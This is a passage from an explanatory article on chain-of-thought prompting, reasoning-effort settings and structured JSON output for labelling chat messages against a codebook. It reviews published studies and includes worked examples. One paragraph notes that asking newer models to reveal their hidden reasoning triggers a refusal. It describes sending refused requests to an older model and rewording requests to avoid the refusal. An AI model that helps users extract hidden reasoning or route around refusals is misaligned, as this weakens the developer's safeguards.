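The second explanation is about training data. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of asking a model trained on Wikipedia to describe the climate of France's capital. Pages about countries name the capital and pages about cities describe the climate, but a page about a country rarely describes the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two associations that are common in its training data instead of one that is rare.

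The researchers tested this on artificial data, where they could control which variables appeared together. Each data set had 100 variables with values of 0 or 1, some of which influenced others. The training samples showed only small neighbourhoods of related variables, and some strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample. The researchers then gave a trained transformer the value of one variable in such a pair and compared its estimate for the other with the true probability.

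Direct estimates for these pairs drifted towards the second variable's overall frequency, which is what one would guess without knowing the first. The estimates were much better when the model generated the variables in between, even when it chose them itself. This worked only when the training samples were local, not when variables appeared together regardless of how closely they were related. Prystawski and colleagues also proved that, for a simple chain of variables, going through the intermediate ones gives a less biased estimate. A plausible cause of the inconsistency in the formula is therefore that the model learned the relationships between neighbouring variables well but the direct relationship between distant ones badly.

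What the model writes at each step also seems to matter. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, fine-tuned a small model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version wrote only the operations ("subtract 10 from both sides"). Others also wrote the resulting equation, here −4(2x + 13) = −132, after every operation or every few operations. Versions that wrote the equation more often were more accurate, and the one that wrote only operations did no better than a model with no reasoning.

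Writing the equation also made the models more fragile. The researchers replaced some of the models' operations with random ones, such as adding 5 to both sides, which a careful solver can undo. At a replacement rate of 20%, the model that wrote the equation every time got 333 problems right, and the one that never wrote it got 473. Models that rely on their written results tend to carry forward any mistakes in them. This may be one reason longer reasoning isn't always better. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work in which accuracy rises and then falls as chains get longer, because each step is another chance for error.

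*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that the instruction only constrains the model to imitate the form of reasoning in its training data, and that the model may imitate bad reasoning as fluently as good. Whether this counts as reasoning matters less for someone labelling texts, because on either view the model should do best when the task resembles procedures that often appear written out in full in its training data.

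### Where published gains come from

In the most thorough survey of results, *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering, containing 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without it. Sprague and colleagues don't treat this 0.7-point difference as an advantage for chain of thought, because reasoning uses more computation, and direct answering might do as well if it used the same amount across several prompts.

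Many of the exceptions involve some hidden logic. One set of moral questions showed a clear gain, but each question requires two separate judgements and then a choice of the option that matches both. A few exceptions are harder to explain this way. One is CommitmentBank, where the task is to judge how far a speaker is committed to the truth of a statement, which is uncomfortably close to judging whether a chat message is a promise. Another is a private data set for rating dialogues, although the studies of essay scoring in the same survey found no improvement.

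Published papers may favour tasks where a method works, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets. They adapted the answer extraction to each model and dataset, which makes parsing failures like those seen with StrategyQA in 2022 less likely. The results matched the survey. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while questions about commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension showed little or no difference. Adding worked examples to the prompt hardly changed which tasks benefited.

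Outside mathematics and formal logic, 59 of 182 combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically significant improvement. But 26 of the 59 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, or its harder successor MMLU Pro, and both include mathematics. Questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's response accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU.

This result is slightly circular. The equals sign often comes from the response, so the test partly shows that reasoning helps when the model finds something to calculate. We also can't use it to predict which questions those will be. For questions without an equals sign, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when reasoning would help.

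### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues divided the work into two stages to find out why calculation is special. Planning means extracting the relevant quantities from the text and stating how they relate. Execution means working through that plan to an answer. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. The plan is that the true number times 1.2 equals 48, and execution gives 40.

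Sprague and colleagues had models write a plan for solving each problem as a Python program, or as logical formulas for logic problems, and then tried three ways of executing it. The model either stated the answer immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or handed it to software. On many datasets, answering immediately from the plan gave less than half the benefit of reasoning, while working through it gave much more. Software usually did best, and the researchers call chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to it.

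So most of the benefit seems to come from execution. This fits the error counts for Plan-and-Solve prompting, which did not reduce the number of misunderstood problems. The experiment can't show that reasoning never helps with planning, because it used only mathematics and logic problems, where the plan is usually easy to find and everyone agrees on what counts as correct.

### Newer tests of the pattern

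The models in Sprague and colleagues' experiments were current in 2024 but are now far behind the newest ones. Later work mostly supports the pattern, but much of it uses models that are nearly as old. In Kurtulush's experiment, which is the closest to a replication, the gains were 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, and 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC (a set of school science questions).

Kurtulush had registered a prediction that reasoning would have no effect or cause harm on these easier-to-parallelise questions, but no harm appeared. After scoring errors in an earlier version of the study were corrected, the only significant loss was 28.7 points, for the smallest model on a programming test. However, the models had little room to improve on ARC, where they already scored 82% to 95% without reasoning, possibly because they had seen the questions in training. *The Periodic Table of LLM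 Reasoning*, a survey from June 2026, still presents Sprague and colleagues' conclusion as the state of knowledge.

Results on legal texts are mixed. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) tested nine models on CaseHOLD, where the model must pick the correct summary of what a court decided. Reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of seven models, by 8.8 to 37.2 points, and raised that of Claude 3.5 Haiku by 19.2. The paper suggests that the seven models lost track of the answer format while they reasoned. If so, the losses may be due more to failed answer extraction than to worse legal judgement. Format problems can also exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. On questions about whether a contract supports a given statement, one model gained 43.8 points from reasoning, mainly because many of its direct answers had been unreadable.

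Newer models can run with or without trained reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared the two modes on tasks involving individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. This is only indirect evidence about prompting, because the comparison tests a trained mode.

### When thinking makes things worse

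An average gain near zero can hide losses on some tasks. To look for such losses, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six tasks from psychology experiments in which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Written reasoning made language models do much worse on three of the six tasks.

In the first task, the model saw 15 strings of letters produced by an artificial grammar and had to say whether a new string followed the same hidden rules. The test included 4,400 such problems from 100 grammars, and each wrong string differed from a valid one by a single letter. People often learn to recognize these patterns without being able to state them. In the second task, the model saw a photo-like image of a face and had to find the same person among five candidates who all fitted the same verbal description.

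The third task involved learning the labels of ten vehicles over repeated rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. The most reliable strategy was to remember the plates. Results for the three models that did all three tasks were:

| Direct answering → chain of thought | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
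|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, accuracy (%) | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Faces, accuracy (%) | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Vehicles, rounds needed (fewer is better) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

The paper's most quoted result, a 36.3-point drop on the grammar task, compares two different models. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset of 440 problems, and GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same subset without reasoning. The 23.1-point drop for GPT-4o in the table is better evidence about the effect of the instruction.

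The vehicle task shows most clearly how reasoning can go wrong. With reasoning, GPT-4o stayed at about eight correct vehicles out of ten even after 15 rounds, the same accuracy as the general rule. The correct labels were all in the context, but the model kept reasoning from the rule. Reasoning was harmful because the model chose this poor procedure by default. When Liu and colleagues explicitly told it to match licence plates on an easier version of the task, the disadvantage disappeared.

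On the other three tasks, models did not consistently share the human weakness. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions between two statements from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences, though Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got slightly worse. It made no significant difference when models judged how water behaves in tilted cups. It usually helped them choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features, which overloads human memory but not a model's context. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest version because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

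Liu and colleagues chose these tasks hoping to find losses, so the tasks are not typical. But when they compared their 50 results with random draws from 378 of Sprague and colleagues' comparisons, none of the 100,000 draws had as large an average loss. Psychology is therefore a useful guide to where reasoning might do harm, though its predictions held for only three of the six tasks.

### Which interpretive tasks have steps to execute

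None of this evidence comes from coding chat messages, and results from actual annotation projects are a better guide where they exist. But the split between planning and execution gives a way to guess in advance. Suppose the codebook for the public-goods experiment has three rules, which apply in order:

1. If the message does not refer to the speaker's own future contribution, label it "empty talk".
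2. If it names no amount, label it "empty talk".
3. If it depends on what others do, label it "promise" only if they can still meet the condition in this round.

To classify "I'll put in everything if you all do", the model has to determine that the speaker refers to a future contribution, that "everything" is an amount, and that the others can still put in everything. The label "promise" follows from these three findings. Combining them is execution, and reasoning should make it more reliable, particularly if the model writes down each finding instead of only mentioning the rule.

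But combining three yes-or-no findings is easy. In Kurtulush's results, the accuracy of direct answers to word problems barely fell until the problems took more than three steps. If the model returned the three findings separately, a few lines of code could apply the rules without error, much as software executed plans better than chain of thought did. The hard part is deciding whether "I'd probably go all in" names an amount or commits the speaker to anything. In Sprague and colleagues' terms this is planning, because it turns the text into facts that the rules can use, and their results give little reason to expect written reasoning to help much with it.

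Other tasks require more steps. A grading scheme may require the model to award points on eight criteria, deduct some for errors and convert the total to a grade. A code may apply only if at least three different speakers in a transcript raise the same complaint. The model also needs earlier information to interpret some messages. To understand "Same as last time", it must look up what the player contributed in the previous round, which resembles the question about France's capital.

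At the other end are single judgements, such as whether a message is sarcastic or whether a passage treats Du Bois as a symbol of an era. These have no intermediate results to record, so a sensible starting guess is that written reasoning has an average effect close to zero. Trained reasoning may sometimes help even here. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking improved answers about social and pragmatic intent, apparently by moving the model away from an overly literal first reading, but worsened answers to some questions about the scope of words. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models were more often wrong about other people's mental states when they deliberated for longer. Harder questions could cause both longer deliberation and more errors, but limiting the length of the reasoning also reduced the problem.

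Liu and colleagues' results suggest taking particular care with two kinds of task. The first is applying a codebook with exceptions, because a model that reasons from the general rule may overlook them, as GPT-4o did with the vehicles. The comparison isn't exact, since a codebook states its exceptions while the models had to learn theirs from feedback, but it still seems wise to instruct the model in the prompt to check the exceptions first. The second is a task that the team teaches by example and whose labels it can't fully explain, which resembles the artificial grammar.

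Reasoning can also make a doubtful label look certain. Suppose a model analyzing "I'll put in everything if you all do" has a 60% chance of starting with "The player commits to a contribution" and a 40% chance of starting with "The player avoids any commitment". Once the model has written either sentence, the probability of the matching label is close to 1, so a single run doesn't show the 60–40 split. If the model had answered directly, the probabilities of the two label tokens might have shown the doubt.

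## The instruction in models that already reason

The 2022 trigger phrase prompted models to produce reasoning that they were already capable of but rarely produced. Developers have since trained models to reason before answering without being asked. A researcher using one of these models mainly chooses how much it reasons. It is less clear whether an instruction to think step by step still helps.

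### How reasoning moved from the prompt into the model

Developers can fine-tune a model on written solutions, as Nye and colleagues did with scratchpads, but then somebody has to supply the solutions. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs only problems and their correct answers. The model writes many chains of thought for the same problem, each ending in an answer. In the simplest version, software gives a reward of 1 to an answer that matches the reference and 0 to any other. The training algorithm then changes the weights so that the rewarded chains become more probable. With $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for a chain of thought and $a$ for an answer, it increases the average reward

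$$J = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \sum_{a} p(a \mid x, z)\, r(a)$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for answer $a$. In the invented example of Ana, Ben and Cal, only "55" earns a reward, so $J$ starts at about 0.79. Training raises it by making the chain with Cal's correct $19 more probable and the chain with $29 less so. Nobody has to write or grade the steps in between.

This simple reward ignores length, so a model can learn to write long chains in which it checks results and abandons failed attempts. OpenAI writes in *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to early reasoning models such as o3, that it trained them to "think longer and harder about complex tasks".

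The method suits mathematics and programming better than interpretation. Software can check whether the pot holds $55, but for a message like "I'll put in everything if you all do" it can only check whether the label matches one that a person assigned. Habits learned on mathematics may carry over to interpretive tasks, but large gains on mathematics are weak evidence that they do.

### Four conditions that studies often mix

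| | No instruction to reason | Instruction to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in reasoning absent or off | Direct answering | Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting |
| Built-in reasoning on | Built-in reasoning alone | Instruction added to built-in reasoning |

Kojima and colleagues compared the two cells in the top row. A researcher has to run the same model with its reasoning on and off to measure the effect of built-in reasoning. Comparing cells within the bottom row shows whether the old phrase still helps.

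Comparisons between different models are common and much harder to interpret. OpenAI quotes a customer, SafetyKit, whose accuracy on its hardest image classification tasks was 50% with GPT-4o and 88% with the reasoning model o1. Reasoning may explain the gain, but the two models could also differ in how well they read images.

An instruction or setting also does not guarantee the intended behaviour. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), GPT-4 sometimes wrote no reasoning after "Let's think step-by-step", and sometimes gave its reasoning after the score, when it could no longer affect the score. Explicitly telling GPT-4 to give its reasons first fixed the order, but performance was still 0.15 lower than without the instruction.

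Models may also reason when they are set or told not to. Google warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may write reasoning-style text in its answer even with a thinking budget of 0. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, Claude Fable 5.2 kept reasoning at medium and higher settings when the prompt told it to answer directly. Researchers who don't check the outputs and token counts may therefore be comparing different conditions from the ones they report.

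### Effort settings

Users control the amount of built-in reasoning with a parameter in the request. OpenAI calls it reasoning effort, and its values run from "none" to "max", though few models accept all of them. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five levels, from "low", at which Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, to "max", at which it always reasons and has no limit on depth. Google offers up to four levels on its Gemini 3 models. Many of the stronger models have no setting that turns reasoning off:

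| Model | Can the user turn built-in reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No, the lowest level is "low" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Almost, "minimal" uses as few reasoning tokens as possible |

Direct answering is therefore unavailable on some of the models that researchers would most like to test.

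An effort level guides how much a model reasons but doesn't fix the number of tokens. Models reason longer about requests that seem difficult, and Claude models at low effort may answer easy ones without reasoning. When labeling thousands of chat messages, a model might reason about every conditional offer but label the message "ok" immediately. This is a sensible use of tokens, but the resulting data set mixes labels produced with and without reasoning, and whether the model reasoned may be related to the label it gave.

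Reasoning tokens also count toward the output limit. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out, because a model that reaches the limit may return no visible answer, and the user still pays for the reasoning. The missing labels are probably not a random sample, since harder messages tend to need more tokens.

Some older controls are also lost. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells users to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". At any other setting, the researcher can't choose greedy decoding or use the probabilities of the labels "promise" and "empty talk" to see how doubtful a label was.

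### What an analyst can see and store

With the 2022 method, the chain of thought was ordinary output that anyone could save. The large developers now hide it. OpenAI returns the number of reasoning tokens, and a summary if the user asks for one. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude users get at most a summary written by a different model, and the newest Claude models omit it by default. They also return an encrypted copy of the reasoning so that a later request can continue from it. On several of these models, only the account that created the copy, or a linked account, can use it. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with an encrypted signature and an optional summary. People who run a model with downloadable weights themselves can still save every token.

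A stored rationale may be the chain of thought itself, another model's summary of it, or an explanation the model wrote in its answer after hidden reasoning. These are different kinds of evidence, so researchers should record which one they have, along with the model version, the effort level, the number of reasoning tokens and whether the response was complete. Putting the rationale before the label helps less than it did with earlier models, because the model may have settled on the label before writing either.

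Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that asking the model to write out its hidden reasoning can trigger a refusal, in a category called "reasoning_extraction". Users can set up their software to send refused requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but in a labelling project some labels would then come from a different model, perhaps without the researcher noticing. Asking for the words in a message that support a label is probably safer, because the request is about the text and not the model's reasoning. A trial run on a few hundred messages would help check this.

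### Average gains and repeated trials

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction on five non-reasoning and three reasoning models. They used GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 of the difficult GPQA science questions. One prompt included "Think step by step." and another told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking". Each model answered every question 25 times in each condition, giving 4,950 answers per model and condition.

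The table shows the change in percentage points from the direct prompt to the step-by-step prompt:

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions right in all 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | Significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4 (not significant) | Significant fall |
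| o3-mini (reasoning) | +2.9 | No notable change |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +3.1 | No notable change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro became more accurate on average, yet it got 34 fewer of the 198 questions right every time. Both can happen because the two measures respond to different questions. If a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $q_i$, its average accuracy is the mean of $q_i$, while the expected share of questions it gets right 25 times in a row is the mean of $q_i^{25}$. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, with these invented probabilities:

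| | $q$ on easy questions | $q$ on hard questions | Average accuracy | Right in all 25 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 1.00 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Chain of thought | 0.97 | 0.60 | 78.5% | 23% |

Reasoning helps a lot on the hard questions and introduces a 3% error rate on the easy ones. The average rises by 16 points, but the model now gets fewer than half of the easy questions right in all 25 trials, since 0.97²⁵ is about 0.47. Meincke and colleagues interpret their results similarly, as occasional errors on questions the model would otherwise get right.

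For a researcher who labels each message once, average accuracy is more relevant. The stricter measure matters if a rerun has to reproduce every correct label. It is very strict, because a model that is right 99% of the time on a question still has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 trials.

The gains also depend on the baseline. In a third condition, with no instruction about reasoning and no required answer format, many of the non-reasoning models wrote out some reasoning anyway. Meincke and colleagues found that asking these models to reason made little difference. Part of the gain in the table therefore comes from forbidding reasoning in the direct prompt. The direct prompt may also have shortened the reasoning models' built-in reasoning, in which case adding the phrase to an ordinary prompt would help them by even less than 3 points.

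The instruction made requests take 35% to 600% longer on the non-reasoning models and 20% to 80% longer (10 to 20 seconds) on the reasoning models. That delay isn't worth a gain of about 3 points, let alone a loss. The exact figures won't apply to annotation with a current model, because the tested models are now old and science questions have a single correct answer. But there is little reason to expect the instruction to help more in models with better built-in reasoning.

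### What developers now advise

OpenAI called step-by-step prompts "unnecessary" for its early reasoning models and said they could sometimes make results worse. Its *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 extends the advice to detailed procedures. It recommends describing the outcome, the criteria for success and the rules on evidence, and avoiding step-by-step process guidance "unless the exact path matters". Prompts for older models often prescribed a process because those models needed the help, but with GPT-5.5 the extra instructions can add noise or make answers mechanical. The sample prompts in OpenAI's newer GPT-6 guide cover topics such as initiative, writing style and testing, and none includes an instruction to reason step by step.

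Anthropic reports that the instruction "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a handwritten plan. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends starting with general instructions that describe the preferred outcome.

A phrase in the prompt can still roughly control reasoning effort. Anthropic gives "Please think hard before responding." as a way to encourage reasoning on a single message, but warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording and recommends adjusting the effort level first. OpenAI warns that higher effort can lead to overthinking and worse output if a prompt contains conflicting instructions. A codebook with two incompatible rules is one example. OpenAI also lists classification among the uses for the "none" effort setting when speed is critical, but that advice probably suits sorting support emails better than applying a difficult codebook.

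The original technique remains a fallback when built-in reasoning is off. Anthropic suggests asking the model to think through the problem and then put its final answer between tags so that software can extract it. This resembles Kojima and colleagues' two-call method, except that the tags replace the second call. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports that prompts can also push GPT-5.1 towards more careful reasoning when its reasoning effort is set to "none". However, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends low effort over turning reasoning off, because it gives better results on most tasks at a similar cost. The fallback can also trigger a refusal on some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

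The developers publish few of the tests behind this advice, and much of the advice concerns programming and other long tasks in which the model uses tools. It is a reasonable starting point for annotation, but a researcher with a few hundred labelled messages can test it directly.

### What an instruction can still specify

The warning against prescribing steps doesn't cover the rules of a codebook, because those rules define the label. Under the three rules for the chat messages, "I'll match whatever Ben puts in" is empty talk, since the second rule requires an amount. A model that started with the third rule, on conditional offers, might find that Ben can still contribute and label the message a promise. The order matters here, and Anthropic also recommends numbered steps when order or completeness is important. A simple test is whether a human coder who ignored the instruction could end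 up with a different label, which is true of "Apply the rules in this order" but mostly not of "think step by step".

For a reasoning model, the instruction might read:

> Label the message "promise" or "empty talk". Apply the three rules in order and stop at the first one that settles the label. Check each rule's exceptions before you apply it. Quote the words in the message that support the label. If you don't have the information you need, answer "unclear".

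The researcher can check the quotation even though the reasoning is hidden. Software can search the message for the quoted words and flag any that are missing, and a person can then judge whether the rest support the label.

The "unclear" option follows OpenAI's advice to specify what the model should do when evidence is missing, so that it doesn't treat missing evidence as a "no". Without this option, if a player writes "Same as last time" and the prompt doesn't include the previous round, the second rule would classify a possible promise as empty talk.

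## Building an analysis pipeline with a reasoning step and fixed output fields

To label thousands of chat messages, a researcher needs software that sends each message to the model with the codebook, reads the response, checks it and stores a record. The details of this pipeline, such as the order of the fields in the record, can matter as much as the instruction to reason.

### Preparing the codebook

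In Dunivin's workflow, two human coders first labelled 111 Du Bois passages and resolved their disagreements by discussion to produce reference labels. Dunivin then had GPT-4 label the same passages and justify every decision. When the justifications repeatedly showed the same misreading, Dunivin rewrote the definition and tried again. Some revisions fixed the problem, but others caused errors in passages that GPT-4 had previously labelled correctly.

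Many of the revisions spelled out things that the human coders already understood. The code "Academic Repute" was for passages in which academics discuss Du Bois, but GPT-4 kept applying it to passages about his standing as an academic. Rewriting the definition didn't fix this, but changing the title to "Out of the Mouth of Academics" did, even with the original definition. Adding words like "explicit" or "implicit" also helped control how much the model inferred from a passage. The model was more likely to follow a rule if it appeared near the start of a definition.

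The codebook for the chat messages needs similar work. People who have watched the game know that "all in" means a player's whole budget, but the model may not count it as an amount unless the codebook defines it as one.

Repeated revision can also fit the definitions too closely to the passages used for testing. Dunivin suggests setting aside some of the reference labels for a final test. The study used the same 111 passages for revision and evaluation, so its results are probably somewhat inflated.

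### Writing the prompt and the schema

Dunivin's prompt has four parts: a role for the model, the definition of a code, a request for a justification, and a request for a decision in a fixed format. A version for the chat messages might be:

> You will label messages from an experiment in which players decide how much money to put into a common pot.
>
> Apply these rules in order and stop at the first one that settles the label.
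>
> 1. If the message does not refer to the speaker's own future contribution, label it "empty talk".
> 2. If it names no amount, label it "empty talk". "Everything" and "all in" are amounts.
> 3. If it depends on what others do and they can no longer meet the condition in this round, label it "empty talk".
> 4. Label any other message "promise".
>
> If you lack the information to apply a rule, use the label "unclear". First quote the words that matter, then explain how the rules apply, then give the label.
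>
> Contributions so far: {history}
>
> Message: {message}

Software replaces the words in braces for each message. The fourth rule is new because the original three didn't cover unconditional messages such as "I'll put in $10".

The response should be structured output, meaning that it has a fixed machine-readable form. The most common form is JSON, which pairs field names with values. This schema specifies three fields:

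```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "evidence":  {"type": "string"},
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "label": {"type": "string",
              "enum": ["promise", "empty talk", "unclear"]}
  },
  "required": ["evidence", "reasoning", "label"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "enum" line lists the permitted labels, and the last line rules out extra fields. A record for the running example could be:

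```json
{
  "evidence": "I'll put in everything if you all do",
  "reasoning": "The speaker refers to a future contribution and names an amount. The others can still put in everything this round.",
  "label": "promise"
}
```

The model doesn't need to return the message's number, because the software already has it and the model might copy it wrongly.

The "unclear" label gives the model an alternative to guessing. In later work, Dunivin told GPT-4o-mini to classify authors as "man" or "woman", and it often returned "none". Dunivin rightly treats this as a failure to follow instructions. But a schema that permitted only those two values would have replaced each "none" with a guess, and nobody could have told the guesses from the other labels.

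### Why the label comes last

With $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the label, the two possible orders give

$$\text{label last: } p(z \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, z) \qquad \text{label first: } p(a \mid x)\,p(z \mid x, a)$$

If the label comes before the reasoning $z$, the label's probability doesn't depend on $z$. The model in effect answers directly and then justifies that answer. For example, if it has already written "empty talk", the most likely continuation is an argument for "empty talk".

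*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how answering before reasoning affects accuracy on mathematics and arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-7B, which generates text from left to right, got only about 23% of GSM8K problems right when it had to answer first. The paper reports relative drops in accuracy of up to 67% compared with reasoning first.

They also tested LLaDA, a diffusion model, which starts with a fully masked response and fills in the positions it is most confident about first. Its accuracy on GSM8K was about 55% in either order. On the hardest of their own arithmetic problems, LLaDA typically filled in the answer at around step 203 of 256, even though the answer came first in the text. When forced to work from left to right, it filled in the answer at around step 13. So the important factor is when the model commits to the answer, which for ordinary language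 models depends on where the answer is in the text.

A pipeline can accidentally put the answer before the reasoning. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a JSON record with a reason and an answer. With OpenAI's JSON setting on, every response to one task put the answer first, so the model answered directly instead of using chain of thought. An ordinary schema check would not have caught this because field order has no meaning in JSON, so the software has to check the order in the raw text.

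*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that putting the conclusion first undid the benefit of a structured reasoning prompt. These results come mostly from multi-step problems. The order may matter less for reasoning models and for single judgements, where reasoning may have little effect on accuracy.

*Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) proposes a simple test that runs each question once with the reasoning before the answer and once with it after, then compares the two answers. The paper treats any inconsistency as a sign that at least one answer is a hallucination. For chat messages, an inconsistency might only mean that the message is ambiguous, but a few hundred paired runs would still show how often the reasoning changes the label.

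The order of the other two fields is a smaller trade-off. Putting the quote first ties the reasoning to specific words. But if the model quotes only "I'll put in everything", its reasoning may miss the condition, even though the full message is still in the context.

Field names matter too, since they become part of the context. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, compared a reasoning field called "steps" with one whose name was a full instruction to solve the problem step by step. When the schema used the longer name but the prompt still described the field as "steps", Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. When the prompt used the longer name as well, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68.5%. Not every model did best with matching names, but using the same names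 in the prompt and the schema is a sensible default.

### Five ways to get valid fields

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | Nothing | Extra text, missing fields, invented labels |
| JSON mode | Valid JSON | Wrong fields, labels or order |
| Schema enforcement | The required fields and permitted labels | Wrong contents |
| Function calling | Depends on whether the provider enforces the schema | The model may have to fill in the fields before it has reasoned |
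| Second call that reformats free text | Depends on the method used in the second call | The label may change between calls |

The guarantees for JSON mode and schema enforcement apply only to complete responses. A response that hits the length limit may end in the middle of a field.

A request in the prompt is often enough to get output in a fixed format. Dunivin told GPT-4 to write a fixed tag followed by the list of codes and nothing else, and a script searched for the tag. But with thousands of messages, even a small failure rate leaves many records to repair.

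Function calling was designed to let models operate other software. The developer describes a function, such as "save_label", and the model returns values for its inputs, which here are the three fields. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), which tested mathematical reasoning, reports that Claude's response format allows ordinary text before the function call, so the model can reason first. If the developer forces an immediate call, the model can't write out its reasoning beforehand.

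The last method uses Kojima and colleagues' answer call to extract a whole record instead of a single answer. The model first responds freely, and a second call converts the response to JSON. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) recommend separating reasoning from formatting, either with a second call or through built-in reasoning, because this recovers most of the accuracy that models can lose under format requirements. The second call can introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B, so it makes sense to store the free-text response alongside the JSON.

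### How constrained decoding works

Schema enforcement usually relies on constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a simple JSON grammar, where the only tokens allowed after an opening brace are a quotation mark, which starts a field name, and a closing brace.

If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and $V$ is the set of valid tokens, the software picks from

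$$q(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in V \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It sets the probabilities of invalid tokens to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. Suppose the model has written the evidence and the reasoning and is about to write the label. With invented probabilities, and assuming that each word below is one token, the step looks like this:

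| Next token | $p$ | Valid? | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| conditional | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| promise | 0.24 | Yes | 0.53 |
| empty | 0.16 | Yes | 0.36 |
| unclear | 0.05 | Yes | 0.11 |
| All others | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The valid tokens have a total probability of 0.45, so "promise" has a probability of 0.24/0.45, or about 0.53, after masking. It is still 1.5 times as probable as "empty" because, as *XGrammar* (2024) points out, masking preserves the relative probabilities of the valid tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the 0.45 the "feasible mass". The smaller this mass is, the more the constraint changes the model's distribution.

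In this example, the model would most likely have written "conditional", which is not in the codebook, but the record shows only "promise". I would therefore first run a few hundred messages without enforcement and look at the labels the model invents, since a frequent one may point to a category the codebook lacks.

The software also checks only one token at a time. As Lee and colleagues explain, it doesn't check whether the remaining valid tokens lead to a good completion. Suppose the model gives "promise" a probability of 0.40, "empty gesture" 0.50 and "empty talk" 0.05. The first token "empty" then has a probability of 0.55 and is valid, so greedy decoding picks it over "promise". The only valid continuation is "talk", so the record contains "empty talk", although the model gave "promise" eight times the probability. Using labels that start with different words doesn't prevent this. Listing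 the permitted labels in the prompt should help, because it makes the model less likely to produce labels like "empty gesture".

### Checking and storing the record

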